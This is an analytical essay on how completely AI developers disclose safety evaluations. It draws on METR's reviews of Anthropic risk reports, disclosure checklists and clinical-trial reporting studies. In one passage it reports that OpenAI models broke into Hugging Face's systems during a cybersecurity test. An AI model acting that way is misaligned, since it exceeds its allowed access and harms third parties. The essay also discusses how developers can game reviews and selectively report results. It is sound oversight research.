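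The staff survey was the clearest case of a missing fact that changed a published claim. Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Because most of Anthropic's tests in this area had become too easy for the model, the survey was the company's main evidence that the model could not automate AI research. According to the risk report, no participant believed the model met the threshold.

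The system card had already disclosed that the answers initially differed. Three people had called the replacement likely and two had thought it already possible. Anthropic then contacted all five. METR wrote in its March review that all five then changed their answers to negative, but Anthropic later told METR that one of them had never directly answered the question as intended. The accurate result was fifteen negative answers and one missing answer. METR had made this error two months earlier despite its access to unpublished material.

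The survey's wording, which METR also received, weakened the result further. The most negative answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If fifteen people had each put the chance at 40%, all would have chosen that answer, and Anthropic could still have reported that none believed the model met the threshold. The title and introduction also told participants that the survey would help decide whether a stricter safety level applied. METR did not object to mentioning this purpose, but thought it might nudge people towards answers that ruled out the stricter level.

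### Why fewer objections can mislead

METR's reviews led Anthropic to change its reports. An earlier draft of the 2025 review contained 17 minor and 6 significant issues, but the published version has 9 minor and 3 significant ones. METR calls an issue significant if it adds meaningful uncertainty to a claim without affecting the report's key conclusion.

The number of issues fell from 23 to 12. Some of the 12 in the published review were new, so more than eleven of the original issues must have been removed. Anthropic resolved some of those by talking or writing to METR instead of correcting the report, which settled METR's doubts but gave the public no new information.

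METR handled this better in 2026. It published separate reviews of the Opus 4.6 report as Anthropic supplied it on 11 February and as it stood on 3 March. The second review lists two fewer significant issues and six fewer minor ones. It also marks objections that METR dropped because of private correspondence, so readers can see where METR knew something they did not. METR recommends the February review because it covers the report as originally received. Someone who read only the March review would learn less about how well Anthropic had assessed the risk before METR helped improve the report.

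### When Anthropic redacted METR's own report

In the reviews up to May 2026, facts missing from Anthropic's reports changed METR's opinion more than the redacted passages did. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered four companies, likewise stated that, except where noted, redacted information had not been important to its conclusions. METR's work at Anthropic that autumn was a strong counterexample to the idea that redactions are the lesser problem.

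METR spent 11 weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that METR read internal test scores and data on training, and interviewed people who build the models. METR estimated that by October Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up.

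METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. It found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to keep secret.

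Readers can check whether AI progress sped up more easily than they can check why. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes a published estimate, based on benchmark scores and including unreleased models, that Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that someone who looked only at public models could still have claimed that the underlying pace had not changed, apart from one jump with the Mythos model. He thinks scores from Anthropic's internal models rule that out.

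Anthropic removed most of the reasoning for the 80% figure. It also removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge whether the speed-up could continue. These gaps matter more because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers who saw that evidence might have disagreed with METR, but without it they have little basis for accepting or rejecting METR's judgement.

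Anthropic made these redactions in a document that METR had written. When Anthropic writes its own risk report, it can leave a sensitive fact out of the first draft, and readers will see no sign of the omission. METR included the sensitive facts because its conclusions depended on them, so Anthropic had to remove them, and METR had the right to disclose the removals.

The same fact can therefore be omitted from a developer's report and redacted from a reviewer's. Redactions may well matter less in reports that developers write, but partly because developers can leave out anything they would later have to redact. The November case gives no reason to think that secret evidence is unimportant in general.

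### How much access the reviewers had

Reviewers' conclusions also depend on how long they stay and when they receive the records. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit that studies AI safety, investigated how the models had behaved. They planned to spend two days but needed six, over three visits, and received fuller transcripts only on the last visit.

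If the reviewers had stopped as planned, they would have had to write their account without those transcripts. Readers could not have known from the phrase "independent investigation" how limited the evidence was, so reviewers need to report what they received and when, as well as what they concluded. On 28 July, before the findings came out, METR had published proposals for such investigations, covering the questions they should answer, the access they might require and how to share the findings.

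OpenAI also published a technical report on the incident. In *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that OpenAI's report contained one important new fact and mostly confirmed what people already knew, while METR's findings astonished him. This is one blogger's opinion, but both reports covered the same attack, so the contrast suggests that OpenAI's records contained much of interest that its report did not convey.

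A request for records can also help the developer discover incidents it didn't know about. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's fourth break-in came to light through such a request, before METR had analysed anything.

METR had very different levels of access for its two reviews of the August 2026 risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they called "relatively lightweight". They started before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators.

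For the section on automated research, METR could compare Anthropic's argument with the data from its 11-week assessment. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Anthropic had said in August that it did not believe they had crossed it. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. He reports that Anthropic plans to have better protection against theft and closer monitoring of its AI development by the time AI reaches that point.

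The two reviews covered different subjects, so better access may not explain why METR disputed the threshold in one of them. Still, it's hard to see how METR could have tested a claim about the speed of Anthropic's research with only Anthropic's description of it.

### What METR's agreement is worth

METR broadly accepted Anthropic's main conclusion about risk in all five reviews. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* summarizes METR's position in the October 2026 review as questioning the methodology but affirming that the risk is low. This consistent agreement might suggest that Anthropic's published reports are reliable even though they omit much of the evidence.

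In at least two of the reviews, however, METR relied heavily on evidence from outside the report. In the summary of its May review, METR (2026) wrote that it would likely have disagreed with Anthropic based only on the evidence in the original report. It agreed because its own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. In its March review, METR wrote that it would have been less confident if Opus 4.6 had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident.

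Anthropic did not have that experience when it released Opus 4.6, so METR's agreement is decent evidence that the risk was low but weak evidence that Anthropic had established this before the release. The second point matters more for deciding whether to trust the company's next report.

Anthropic also held a general right to veto METR's reviews of March, May and October 2026, though METR aims to limit such rights to redaction in future. Anthropic could have used this right to keep unfavourable reviews from the public, but a veto in March or May would probably have been noticeable, because Anthropic had allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way. The published reviews are also fairly critical. In May, METR reported the miscounted survey answer and called the evidence for Anthropic's conclusion inadequate, and Anthropic did not veto that review, even though doing so might have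 protected its reputation.

Deliberate deception is a harder problem, and METR has cautioned that its process would not withstand a developer that tried to game it. Details of the 2025 review support this. METR interviewed one employee and could not verify the compute estimates. It asked Anthropic whether any whistleblower had raised concerns about the report or the work behind it, and Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of relevant violations of its policy. In the May review, METR saw only summaries of the conversations in which Anthropic followed up on the survey answers.

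The known errors came to light because Anthropic cooperated. It looked again at the pressure on the model's reasoning and told METR that its first answer might be wrong. It also volunteered the problems with SHADE-Arena and disclosed that one survey answer was missing. A dishonest company could have withheld all three, and METR might never have found out. The reviews are good evidence that outsiders can help an honest developer find mistakes, but almost no evidence about whether outsiders could detect mistakes that a dishonest developer hides.

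The sample is also small, and Anthropic chose to take part. METR has done other work with OpenAI, including the Hugging Face investigation and an October 2025 review of the methods behind OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss. But it lists no comparable review of a risk report from OpenAI, Google or Meta. Companies that expect an unfavourable review have the most reason to decline one, so Anthropic's results may be better than those the others would get.

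## Scoring published reports against checklists

METR could find missing facts because Anthropic showed it unpublished material. Researchers without such access can still compare a published report with a list of what it ought to contain. Several groups have done so, and some compute a completeness score, the share of applicable items that a report discloses.

The usual method is to write the list, read the report, and code each item as present (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). The researchers drop items that don't apply, such as a question about human graders when a program did the grading, and they may give some items more weight than others. The score is then

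S = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where n is the number of applicable items, xᵢ is the code for item i, and wᵢ is its weight. With equal weights, S is the average of the codes.

The choice of weights can decide which report comes out ahead. Suppose two developers each publish a report on the invented network test, and a coder checks four items:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
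| Number of tasks and attempts | 1 | 0 |
| Exact model version | 1 | 0.5 |
| Comparison with human experts | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Result with safeguards off | 0 | 1 |
| **Score with equal weights** | 62.5% | 50% |
| **Score if the last item counts three times** | 41.7% | 66.7% |

Report B scores higher than report A if the safeguards-off result counts for more than one and a half times as much as each other item. A reader worried about attackers who get around the filters would want that heavier weight, while a reader who hopes to repeat the test would get more out of report A. Changing the weights can reverse the order unless one report does at least as well as the other on every item.

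### STREAM and three reports from spring 2025

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) lists 28 items for reports on chemical and biological tests. The standard covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with scored answers. It does not fully cover red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, or experiments with human participants. Twenty-three experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies commented on the drafts.

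| Category | Items | Examples of what a report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The danger that the test concerns, the scores that would be worrying, a sample question |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | The number of questions, the origin of the answer key, the agreement between graders |
| Model elicitation | 3 | The model version, the active safeguards, the prompts, tools and computing limits |
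| Model performance | 3 | Average or best scores, uncertainty, results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | Human experts' scores, or a reason for having none |
| Interpretation of results | 5 | The evidence that would have changed the conclusion, the time for review before release, any disagreements |

Some of the 28 items apply only to certain tests. Three are for tests with human graders and three for tests with automatic graders. Another three are for tests that include a human comparison, and two are for tests that don't. At most 23 items therefore apply to a test that uses only one kind of grader.

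Every checklist item has a minimum and further details. A report earns half a point if it contains the whole minimum, and a full point if it also contains all or most of the further details. Further details alone normally earn nothing. For uncertainty, the minimum is a confidence interval or a similar measure, and the number of runs is a further detail. A report that mentions ten runs but gives no such measure would therefore get zero for that item.

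The information must also appear in the report itself, because McCaslin and colleagues want readers to have all the evidence in one place. If a benchmark's creators measured how well human experts do on it, a developer gets credit only if its report repeats the figures. The score is therefore stricter than a measure of what the public could find out with some effort.

A company can omit a hazardous or commercially sensitive detail without losing points if it gives the detail to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and the report includes that body's attestation (a formal statement that something unpublished is true). This sensibly avoids rewarding dangerous disclosures, but two reports with the same score can differ greatly in how much readers can check for themselves.

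Reed and colleagues applied the list to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three came out between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed. They were among the most detailed reports of the time, so a typical report from the industry would probably have scored lower.

Of 23 items, at least one report fully met eight for at least one test. For another eight, the best that any report managed was partial credit, and none of the reports met the remaining seven. Single tests did considerably worse than this composite of everyone's best work:

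| Report | Test | Items at least partly met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Its best-reported test | 11 of 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Its best-reported tests | 5 of 19 |

McCaslin and colleagues think a report needs full marks on every item before outsiders can scrutinise its tests independently. All three reports failed to meet that demanding standard, but each company could easily have closed some of the gaps by including details that a competitor reported. For example, all three reported a version of the Virology Capabilities Test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the experts' scores but no labelled intervals.

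Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, not with experts, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it had become good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, the model outscored the experts on three of the six tests, and the difference was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. The comparison is rough, and it favours the model on the virology test because the experts took a harder version. Even so, a reader who saw the expert scores would probably take the results more seriously, so the omission is material.

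No developer published a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic's report, for example, described a private set of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". Readers could not tell whether the questions tested factual recall or planning, which greatly affects what a high score means.

The companies may have had reasons for these omissions. Publishing questions about weapons can be dangerous, and published questions can end up in training data. Elicitation methods may help attackers or have commercial value. Reed and colleagues reply that publishing one question with the sensitive words removed carries little risk, and that OpenAI had already published material in that form. They suggest showing the full elicitation details to a third party that can vouch for them.

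Anthropic came closest to stating what would have changed its conclusion, because it published a threshold for each test. But it did not specify what combination of results would have led it to assign a higher risk. Reed and colleagues ask only that the company register in advance an indicative set of results that it would take as a sign of higher risk. This set would not be binding and could be revised.

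These figures describe practice in early 2025, and Reed and colleagues already had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed.

### A hundred thousand published results

Close reading of this kind is slow. Ghosh, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Cards*, instead built software that collects published results and flags what is missing around them. The June 2026 paper covers 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with 101,843 results according to its abstract and 101,955 according to its main text. (The similarly named *EvalCards*, by Dhar and colleagues, is an earlier proposal for documenting evaluations.)

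The software gathers results from leaderboards, testing frameworks and volunteers. It treats "gpt-4" and "OpenAI GPT-4" as the same model, and files each result under a benchmark, a subset and a scoring rule. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to accuracy on MATH-500, one benchmark in the MATH family, as listed by the firm Artificial Analysis. Someone who saw only the name MATH might compare the figure with a score on different questions.

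Ghosh and colleagues checked 28 fields for each benchmark, including its goals, scoring method, intended uses and known limits. The median completeness was 10.7%, equivalent to three fields. Every benchmark had a score and a score type, but explanations of what the score means were mostly missing.

That median may understate what the original papers reported. Much of the descriptive information comes from automatically generated benchmark descriptions, which the software could match to only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The typical benchmark therefore had no such description and presumably scored close to zero on the fields that depend on one, even if its original paper explained everything.

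Another field records whether a benchmark is still maintained. Only developers can fill it, by volunteering the information to Evaluation Cards, and none had done so. The field for a preregistration link was also empty throughout. Removing both fields would raise the median only to about 11.5%, if all fields count equally. The missing descriptions could have a much larger effect.

Ghosh and colleagues argue that the gaps are in the public record itself and would appear on any platform that used the same sources. That seems right, but explanations may have been published outside those sources. The 10.7% figure is therefore good evidence that people who look up a score rarely find an explanation next to it, but weaker evidence that none was ever published.

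The second measure covers the settings needed to repeat a test. For an ordinary benchmark, Ghosh and colleagues required only the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, and the maximum answer length. For tests of agents, they also required the evaluation plan and limits. At least one required setting was missing for 96.5% of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The plan and limits were missing for every agent test.

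Both the developer and an outside party had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. On average, the outside parties reported 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers reported 0.0%. Because the models and benchmarks were the same, the gap can't come from developers choosing tests that are harder to document.

The difference might partly come from the format of the sources, though. Some of the collection comes straight from testing software that can log its settings, whereas a developer's score may come from a table in an announcement. The 180 pairs are also less than half a percent of the collection, and the outsiders left out about five-sixths of the settings too.

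The third result is that 98.2% of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. In most cases that party seems to be an outsider rather than the developer. Results reported only by the developer made up 15.1% for agent benchmarks, 12.5% for general ones and 0.8% for safety benchmarks. The low figure for safety may not apply to the dangerous-capability tests in system cards, because only the developer is likely to report results from a private test like Anthropic's 33 questions.

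Many pairs have only one report, so readers have no second score to compare. How often a second score might disagree depends on which reports are counted. When several parties reported on a pair, their scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 7.2% of cases. In a narrower set of 181 groups, where different organisations reported the same metric, 94 (52%) exceeded it. The threshold does not account for chance variation between runs, so some of these disagreements may be noise.

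### How xAI scored both 14 and 80

Other checklists cover a company's general openness. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, from the sources of their training data to their protection of whistleblowers. A foundation model is a large model that others can build many products on. The average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 but slightly above 37 in 2023. This third edition still seems to be the newest, since Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) presented it as current in mid-October 2026.

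Wan and colleagues also rewrote the indicators, so the comparison with 2024 does not by itself show that companies became much more secretive in a year. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, explains that they made several indicators stricter. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* gives the same comparison with a warning about the new criteria.

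The set of companies also changed. xAI and Midjourney, both new to the index, each scored 14, the lowest scores. Without them the average would have been about 45.5, so they account for some, but not most, of the fall.

In 2024, every company in the index had to submit a report on its own practices. In 2025, Wan and colleagues gathered the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher, which suggests that the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into responding to it.

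Still, some of the decline came from companies disclosing less. AI21 Labs disclosed the computation, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024 but none of them in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31 and Mistral's by 37 points, while Amazon's fell by only 2 and Anthropic's by 5. A harder list would not necessarily lower every company's score by the same amount, so we can't tell from these differences how much of the average decline came from withdrawn information.

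The total score is little help to readers interested in evaluation results, because only 14 of the 100 indicators fall under capabilities, risks and mitigations. Publishing its entire evaluation record would gain a company few points beyond those 14, so it could score above 80 without publishing anything about its tests.

The findings on those indicators are more useful than the total score. Wan and colleagues found that companies test their main models extensively but often reveal little about their methods, or not enough for others to reproduce the results. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions.

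The index's ranking of Anthropic above OpenAI barely depends on how the indicators are weighted. Anthropic earned credit on every indicator that OpenAI did except two: a reward programme for finding flaws and the policy on keeping and deleting data. It also earned credit on others that OpenAI did not. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators had enormous weight.

*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) used a different checklist with explicit weights. Software searched for public documentation on 50 models, and language models then coded each subject as detailed, mentioned or absent.

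| Section | Weight |
|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 25% |
| Critical risks, such as weapons and child safety | 20% |
| Model details | 15% |
| Training data | 15% |
| Intended use | 10% |
| Inputs and outputs | 6% |
| Implementation and sustainability | 5% |
| Risk mitigation | 4% |

The paper's text refers to 23 subsections, but its table of weights lists 36. Nearly half of the total weight goes to safety and critical risks, though the weights within the sections are harder to defend. A report earns two points for giving a model's token count but only one for giving red-teaming results. It earns as much for describing the model's architecture as for describing its resistance to jailbreaks, prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards.

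On this scale, xAI scored about 80%, in the leading group with Microsoft and Anthropic. Meta scored at a similar level, compared with 31 in the Transparency Index. xAI tied for last in that index in the same year.

These results don't necessarily contradict each other. The index has dozens of indicators on training data, computing and product use, while the Atlas focuses heavily on safety. The two teams may also have looked at different models and documents. A "transparency score" for xAI means very little without the name of the checklist used.

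The Atlas is more informative about subjects than about companies. Across the 50 models, documentation lost 148 of a possible 200 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on hallucinations (confident false statements) and 116 on child safety. However, Mamirov and colleagues included vision models in the sample, and their three codes have no option for "not applicable", so a system that only analyses images could lose four points for not discussing deceptive behaviour.

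Most of these lists barely cover the conditions testers worked under. *Audit Cards*, a 2025 proposal by Staufer and colleagues, would have reports cover limits on computing and data access as well as any independent review, according to McCaslin and colleagues. Transcripts arrived late in the Hugging Face investigation, which is a good argument for such a list.

### Whether another coder would agree

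A completeness score is only as good as the coding behind it, and the projects checked this in very different ways.

| Project | Who coded | How they checked |
|---|---|---|
| Trial of STREAM by McCaslin and colleagues | Five people, on two reports | They clarified the wording after feedback |
| Comparison by Reed and colleagues | Two analysts, working separately | All three authors settled disagreements, and the companies could object |
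| Ghosh and colleagues | Software | Two reviewers independently coded the literature behind the list |
| Wan and colleagues | The research team, with AI agents to help find information | The team reviewed what the agents found, and companies could clarify their practices |
| Mamirov and colleagues | Three language models | Majority vote |

Reed and colleagues used the most careful process for reading reports. Each analyst wrote down the reasons for each code, and the group resolved most differences by consensus and a few by vote. Only one analyst did the first reading of the Gemini 2.5 Pro report, because time was short. All three authors had helped write STREAM, so they knew the intended meaning of every item. Someone else using the same rubric might assign different codes, and Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree.

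The two reviewers in Ghosh and colleagues' study agreed closely when they sorted 730 recommendations from 52 papers. Their agreement was 0.865 to 0.895 on Cohen's kappa and 0.916 to 0.964 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. This is evidence that they began the list carefully, but not that the software later found the right information about a benchmark.

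*Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) examines the forms in which vendors describe AI products to public bodies. It reports "high agreement" between two researchers who independently scored vendors' answers on a three-point scale. Model reports are longer and more technical than these forms, so scorers may find it harder to agree on them.

The majority vote in the Atlas is the weakest of these checks because all three language models read the same search results. If a search missed a company's system card, all three would probably mark the information as absent when it wasn't. Mamirov and colleagues report no comparison with human coders. Their method cost less than $3 for all 50 models, so they could easily have afforded a human check on a sample.

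### What a high score leaves open

Even perfect coding would only establish what a report contains. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can meet their whole standard even if its tests are badly flawed, as long as it gives readers enough information to discover the flaws. A developer could give its model one attempt per question and a tiny computing budget, state both facts clearly, and earn full marks for disclosing them. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the score to judge whether a model is safe.

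This is a good defence of the list, since outsiders can't criticise a bad test until they know how it worked. It doesn't justify a ranking as well, because people who read only the total won't learn about the flaws. Ghosh and colleagues avoid the problem by showing which fields are missing, without grades or rankings.

Coders also can't tell whether a statement is true. A checklist with an item for internal disagreements would rightly have credited Anthropic for disclosing that the answers to its staff survey on Opus 4.6 initially differed. But no coder could have seen from the system card that one of the final answers was missing.

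Developers may also tailor their reports to the checklist. Mamirov and colleagues raise this objection to their own weights, since a company could improve the heavily weighted sections and neglect the rest. They reply that their coders require specific detail, that they judge the quality of the documentation as well as its presence, and that selective disclosure will become obvious when people compare a company's reports with those of its peers or with its own earlier ones.

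I find only the last of these replies persuasive, and only in part. A company can describe an unimportant test in great detail, and a language model that gives higher scores for detail will score that description highly too. Comparisons over time would at least show when a company stops reporting something, but not when all companies leave out the same thing.

McCaslin and colleagues worded their items to try to prevent superficial answers. For example, they preferred to ask whether a report describes the question-writers' experience in the field rather than whether it describes how the developer made the test, because the question about experience is hard to answer without giving readers some information.

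Writing reports to satisfy a checklist can still inform the public. When the Transparency Index first required companies to submit reports, in 2024, they responded by publishing new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Checklists become a problem when the easiest items to satisfy are not the ones readers need, for example if a company adds a token count before its red-teaming results.

A more serious weakness is that omitting a test from a report may not lower the developer's score. Under STREAM, coders score each reported test separately. OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 55% of the applicable items for ProtocolQA and 36% for the long-form biological questions, an average of about 46%. If OpenAI had left out the long-form questions, the average would have been 55%. Reed and colleagues published no such average, but anyone who condenses their results into one number per company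 would give companies an incentive to omit the tests they report poorly.

Checklists with fixed subjects partly solve the problem of unpublished results. In the Atlas, a company that publishes nothing on child safety gets zero for that subject, whether or not it ran a test. But if the company ran two child safety tests and published only the better result, its score would not be lower.

To earn credit on some of STREAM's items, a developer must either give results under other test conditions or state that it tried none, and it must state whether its staff disagreed about the results. A developer that says nothing loses points, and a former employee or a later investigation could expose a false denial. In one of the model answers that McCaslin and colleagues wrote for developers, an invented company mentions twelve threat scenarios that it tested but could not describe. A reader of such a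 report would know that the tests exist, but somebody would have to check the company's internal record to confirm the number.

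## Measuring completeness against the internal record

Public checklists can only cover what a developer has disclosed. The EvalEval Coalition, the research group behind the Evaluation Cards website, leaves a cell on the site empty if a developer has published no score. To find out whether the developer ran the test anyway, someone has to compare the published report with the developer's internal record.

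### Three denominators

Completeness in this sense is the number of items a developer published divided by the number that exist. The published items are easy to count, but the total is harder to determine because it depends on what the developer ought to account for.

Suppose a developer planned 36 tests for a new model, dropped 6 and ran the other 30. Its system card reports 24 of those 30. Five of the 30 tests were relevant to the decision to release the model, and the card leaves out two of those five.

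| Denominator | Reported | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 36 tests planned | 24 | 67% |
| 30 tests run | 24 | 80% |
| 5 tests that bore on the release | 3 | 60% |

All three percentages are correct, and the company would presumably quote the 80%.

Only the count of planned tests shows that a developer cancelled a test because the early results looked bad, but it also penalises a developer that dropped a test because it was broken. The count of tests run gives every test equal weight, so a developer can inflate it. If this developer had split a harmless published test into 11 parts, it would have reported 34 of 40 tests, or 85%, without disclosing anything new. The count of decisive tests is closest to what most readers want to know about a release, but somebody has to decide which tests were decisive, and with only five of them, each one changes the result by 20 percentage points.

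The same problem occurs within a single test. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported four harmful cases among 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, but did not report how many of those answers were harmful. If each of the four prompts drew at least one harmful answer, the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.2% to 1.2%. This is the rate that would matter to users, since they receive individual answers. In a preliminary review of nine public disclosures, Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, found only one result that gave both the exact numerator and denominator for a rate of harm.

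### How medicine measured the gap

Drug companies write a clinical study report for each trial. It contains the full methods and results and is often hundreds of pages long. Regulators use these reports, while doctors mostly see a journal article or a short entry in a public registry. Researchers who obtain both the full report and the public version can measure what the public version omits.

Wieseler, Wolfram and colleagues (2013), in *Completeness of Reporting of Patient-Relevant Clinical Trial Outcomes*, compared manufacturers' study reports with public sources for 101 trials. Most of the team worked at the German institute that assesses drugs for the public health insurance system. The institute had asked manufacturers for the reports and had specified in advance which outcomes mattered to patients, such as deaths, symptoms and side effects. The trials had 1,080 of these outcomes. The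 team coded each one as complete, partial, described only in words, or missing, first in the study report and then in the public sources. To count as complete, an outcome needed enough numbers for another researcher to reuse it.

| Outcomes | Complete in study reports | Complete in journals or registries |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,080 | 86% | 39% |
| Deaths (92) | 100% | 53% |
| Serious side effects (101) | 88% | 51% |
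| Side effects of special interest (321) | 84% | 27% |

Here too, the public figure depended on which trials were counted. It was 39% across all the trials and 45% without the 15 that had no public report. A researcher who started from the published articles and asked only for the matching study reports would have arrived at 45% and not learned of those 15 trials.

The study reports were an imperfect standard. They lacked full data on 14% of outcomes, and the public sources were complete for ten outcomes where the study report was not. The sample is a bigger worry, because manufacturers sent study reports voluntarily and the institute did not receive a full one for 167 of the 268 trials it wanted to examine. Wieseler and colleagues also did not measure how often the missing data would have changed anyone's conclusion about a drug.

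Their figures over time give reason to doubt that more model cards will solve the problem. The share of trials with some public report rose from 71% in the early 1990s to 93% after 2005, but public sources still gave complete data on fewer than half of the outcomes in those trials.

In *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues instead used files from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A company that wants to use a trial to win approval for a drug must register the trial with the FDA and specify its methods and main outcome beforehand. The company later submits the results with the raw data, so the FDA's files include trials with unfavorable results. Turner and colleagues searched for publications of all 74 registered trials of 12 antidepressants, which involved 12,564 patients.

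| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive against the verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The companies and researchers had published 51 of the 74 trials, or 69%. Of those 51 articles, 48 (94%) presented a positive result, although the FDA had judged only 51% of the 74 trials positive. The drugs' apparent effect was 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's files. A completeness percentage can't show this distortion, because the distortion depends on which items are missing.

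In the 11 articles that contradicted the FDA, the main outcome named in advance had shown no significant benefit. Nine of the articles omitted that outcome, and two gave it less prominence than a more favorable one. Journal readers could not have noticed the change without the registered plan.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. The share of negative trials published accurately had risen from 4 of 37 (11%, by a slightly different count of the older trials) to 7 of 15 (47%). In between, medical journals had made registration a condition of publication and Congress had required it by law. Turner and colleagues think these changes probably played a major role, but they note that lawsuits and bad publicity might have had a similar effect. They also criticize weak enforcement, noting that the government had left more than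 $5 billion in accrued fines uncollected.

Two of the newer negative trials appeared only in a joint article. Neither had shown a significant benefit, but the article combined them, departed from the original plan for handling patients who dropped out, and highlighted a significant result. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* shows that this was common among the 74 older trials, where 23 of the 32 trials without their own article appeared in pooled ones. An AI developer could do the same by averaging a worrying test result with several harmless ones, and a simple count would still include that test as reported.

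Completeness also depends on the format of the public document. *Timing and Completeness of Trial Results Posted at ClinicalTrials.gov* compares the entry in the American registry with the journal article for 202 trials. Serious side effects were completely reported in 99% of the registry entries and 63% of the articles.

### What carries over to AI

No published study appears to have compared an AI developer's internal record with its system card item by item. METR had enough access to do something close to this, but it assessed whether missing facts mattered and did not count them.

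The nearest measurement is of Chatbot Arena, a public website that ranks models by users' votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that the site let a few companies test several private versions of a model and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In a simulation, picking the best of ten versions raised the top score by about 100 points. Experiments on the real site showed that a company could gain an advantage even by submitting the same model more than once, because scores vary by chance. This is good evidence that selection distorts scores, but it doesn't measure how much of any developer's record is missing from its cards.

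Wieseler and colleagues' design would transfer to AI fairly easily. A reviewer would write the list of items before seeing either document, score the internal record and the system card against it, and publish both scores and the items that appear in only one document. The reviewer would also need to choose the models, or at least report which developers refused, to avoid the problem of the 167 missing study reports.

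Turner and colleagues' design would be harder to copy. Antidepressant trials all test whether a drug works better than a placebo, so it's clear which results a company would like to publish. A high score on a hacking test may help to sell a model but also make it look dangerous, so the direction of any bias is harder to predict. More importantly, nothing like the FDA's files seems to exist for AI tests. A drug trial is hard to keep secret because it needs hundreds of patients and months of work, but a developer can run another version of an AI test in an afternoon and delete the results.

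### Registering tests and listing runs

Registering a test in advance means telling the public or a trusted third party what you will do before you do it. For the invented network test, the developer would register the 40 exercises, the 10 attempts at each, the three checkpoints, the two safeguard settings, the treatment of crashed runs and the score it would consider worrying. If the system card then omitted the middle checkpoint, readers could see that it was missing.

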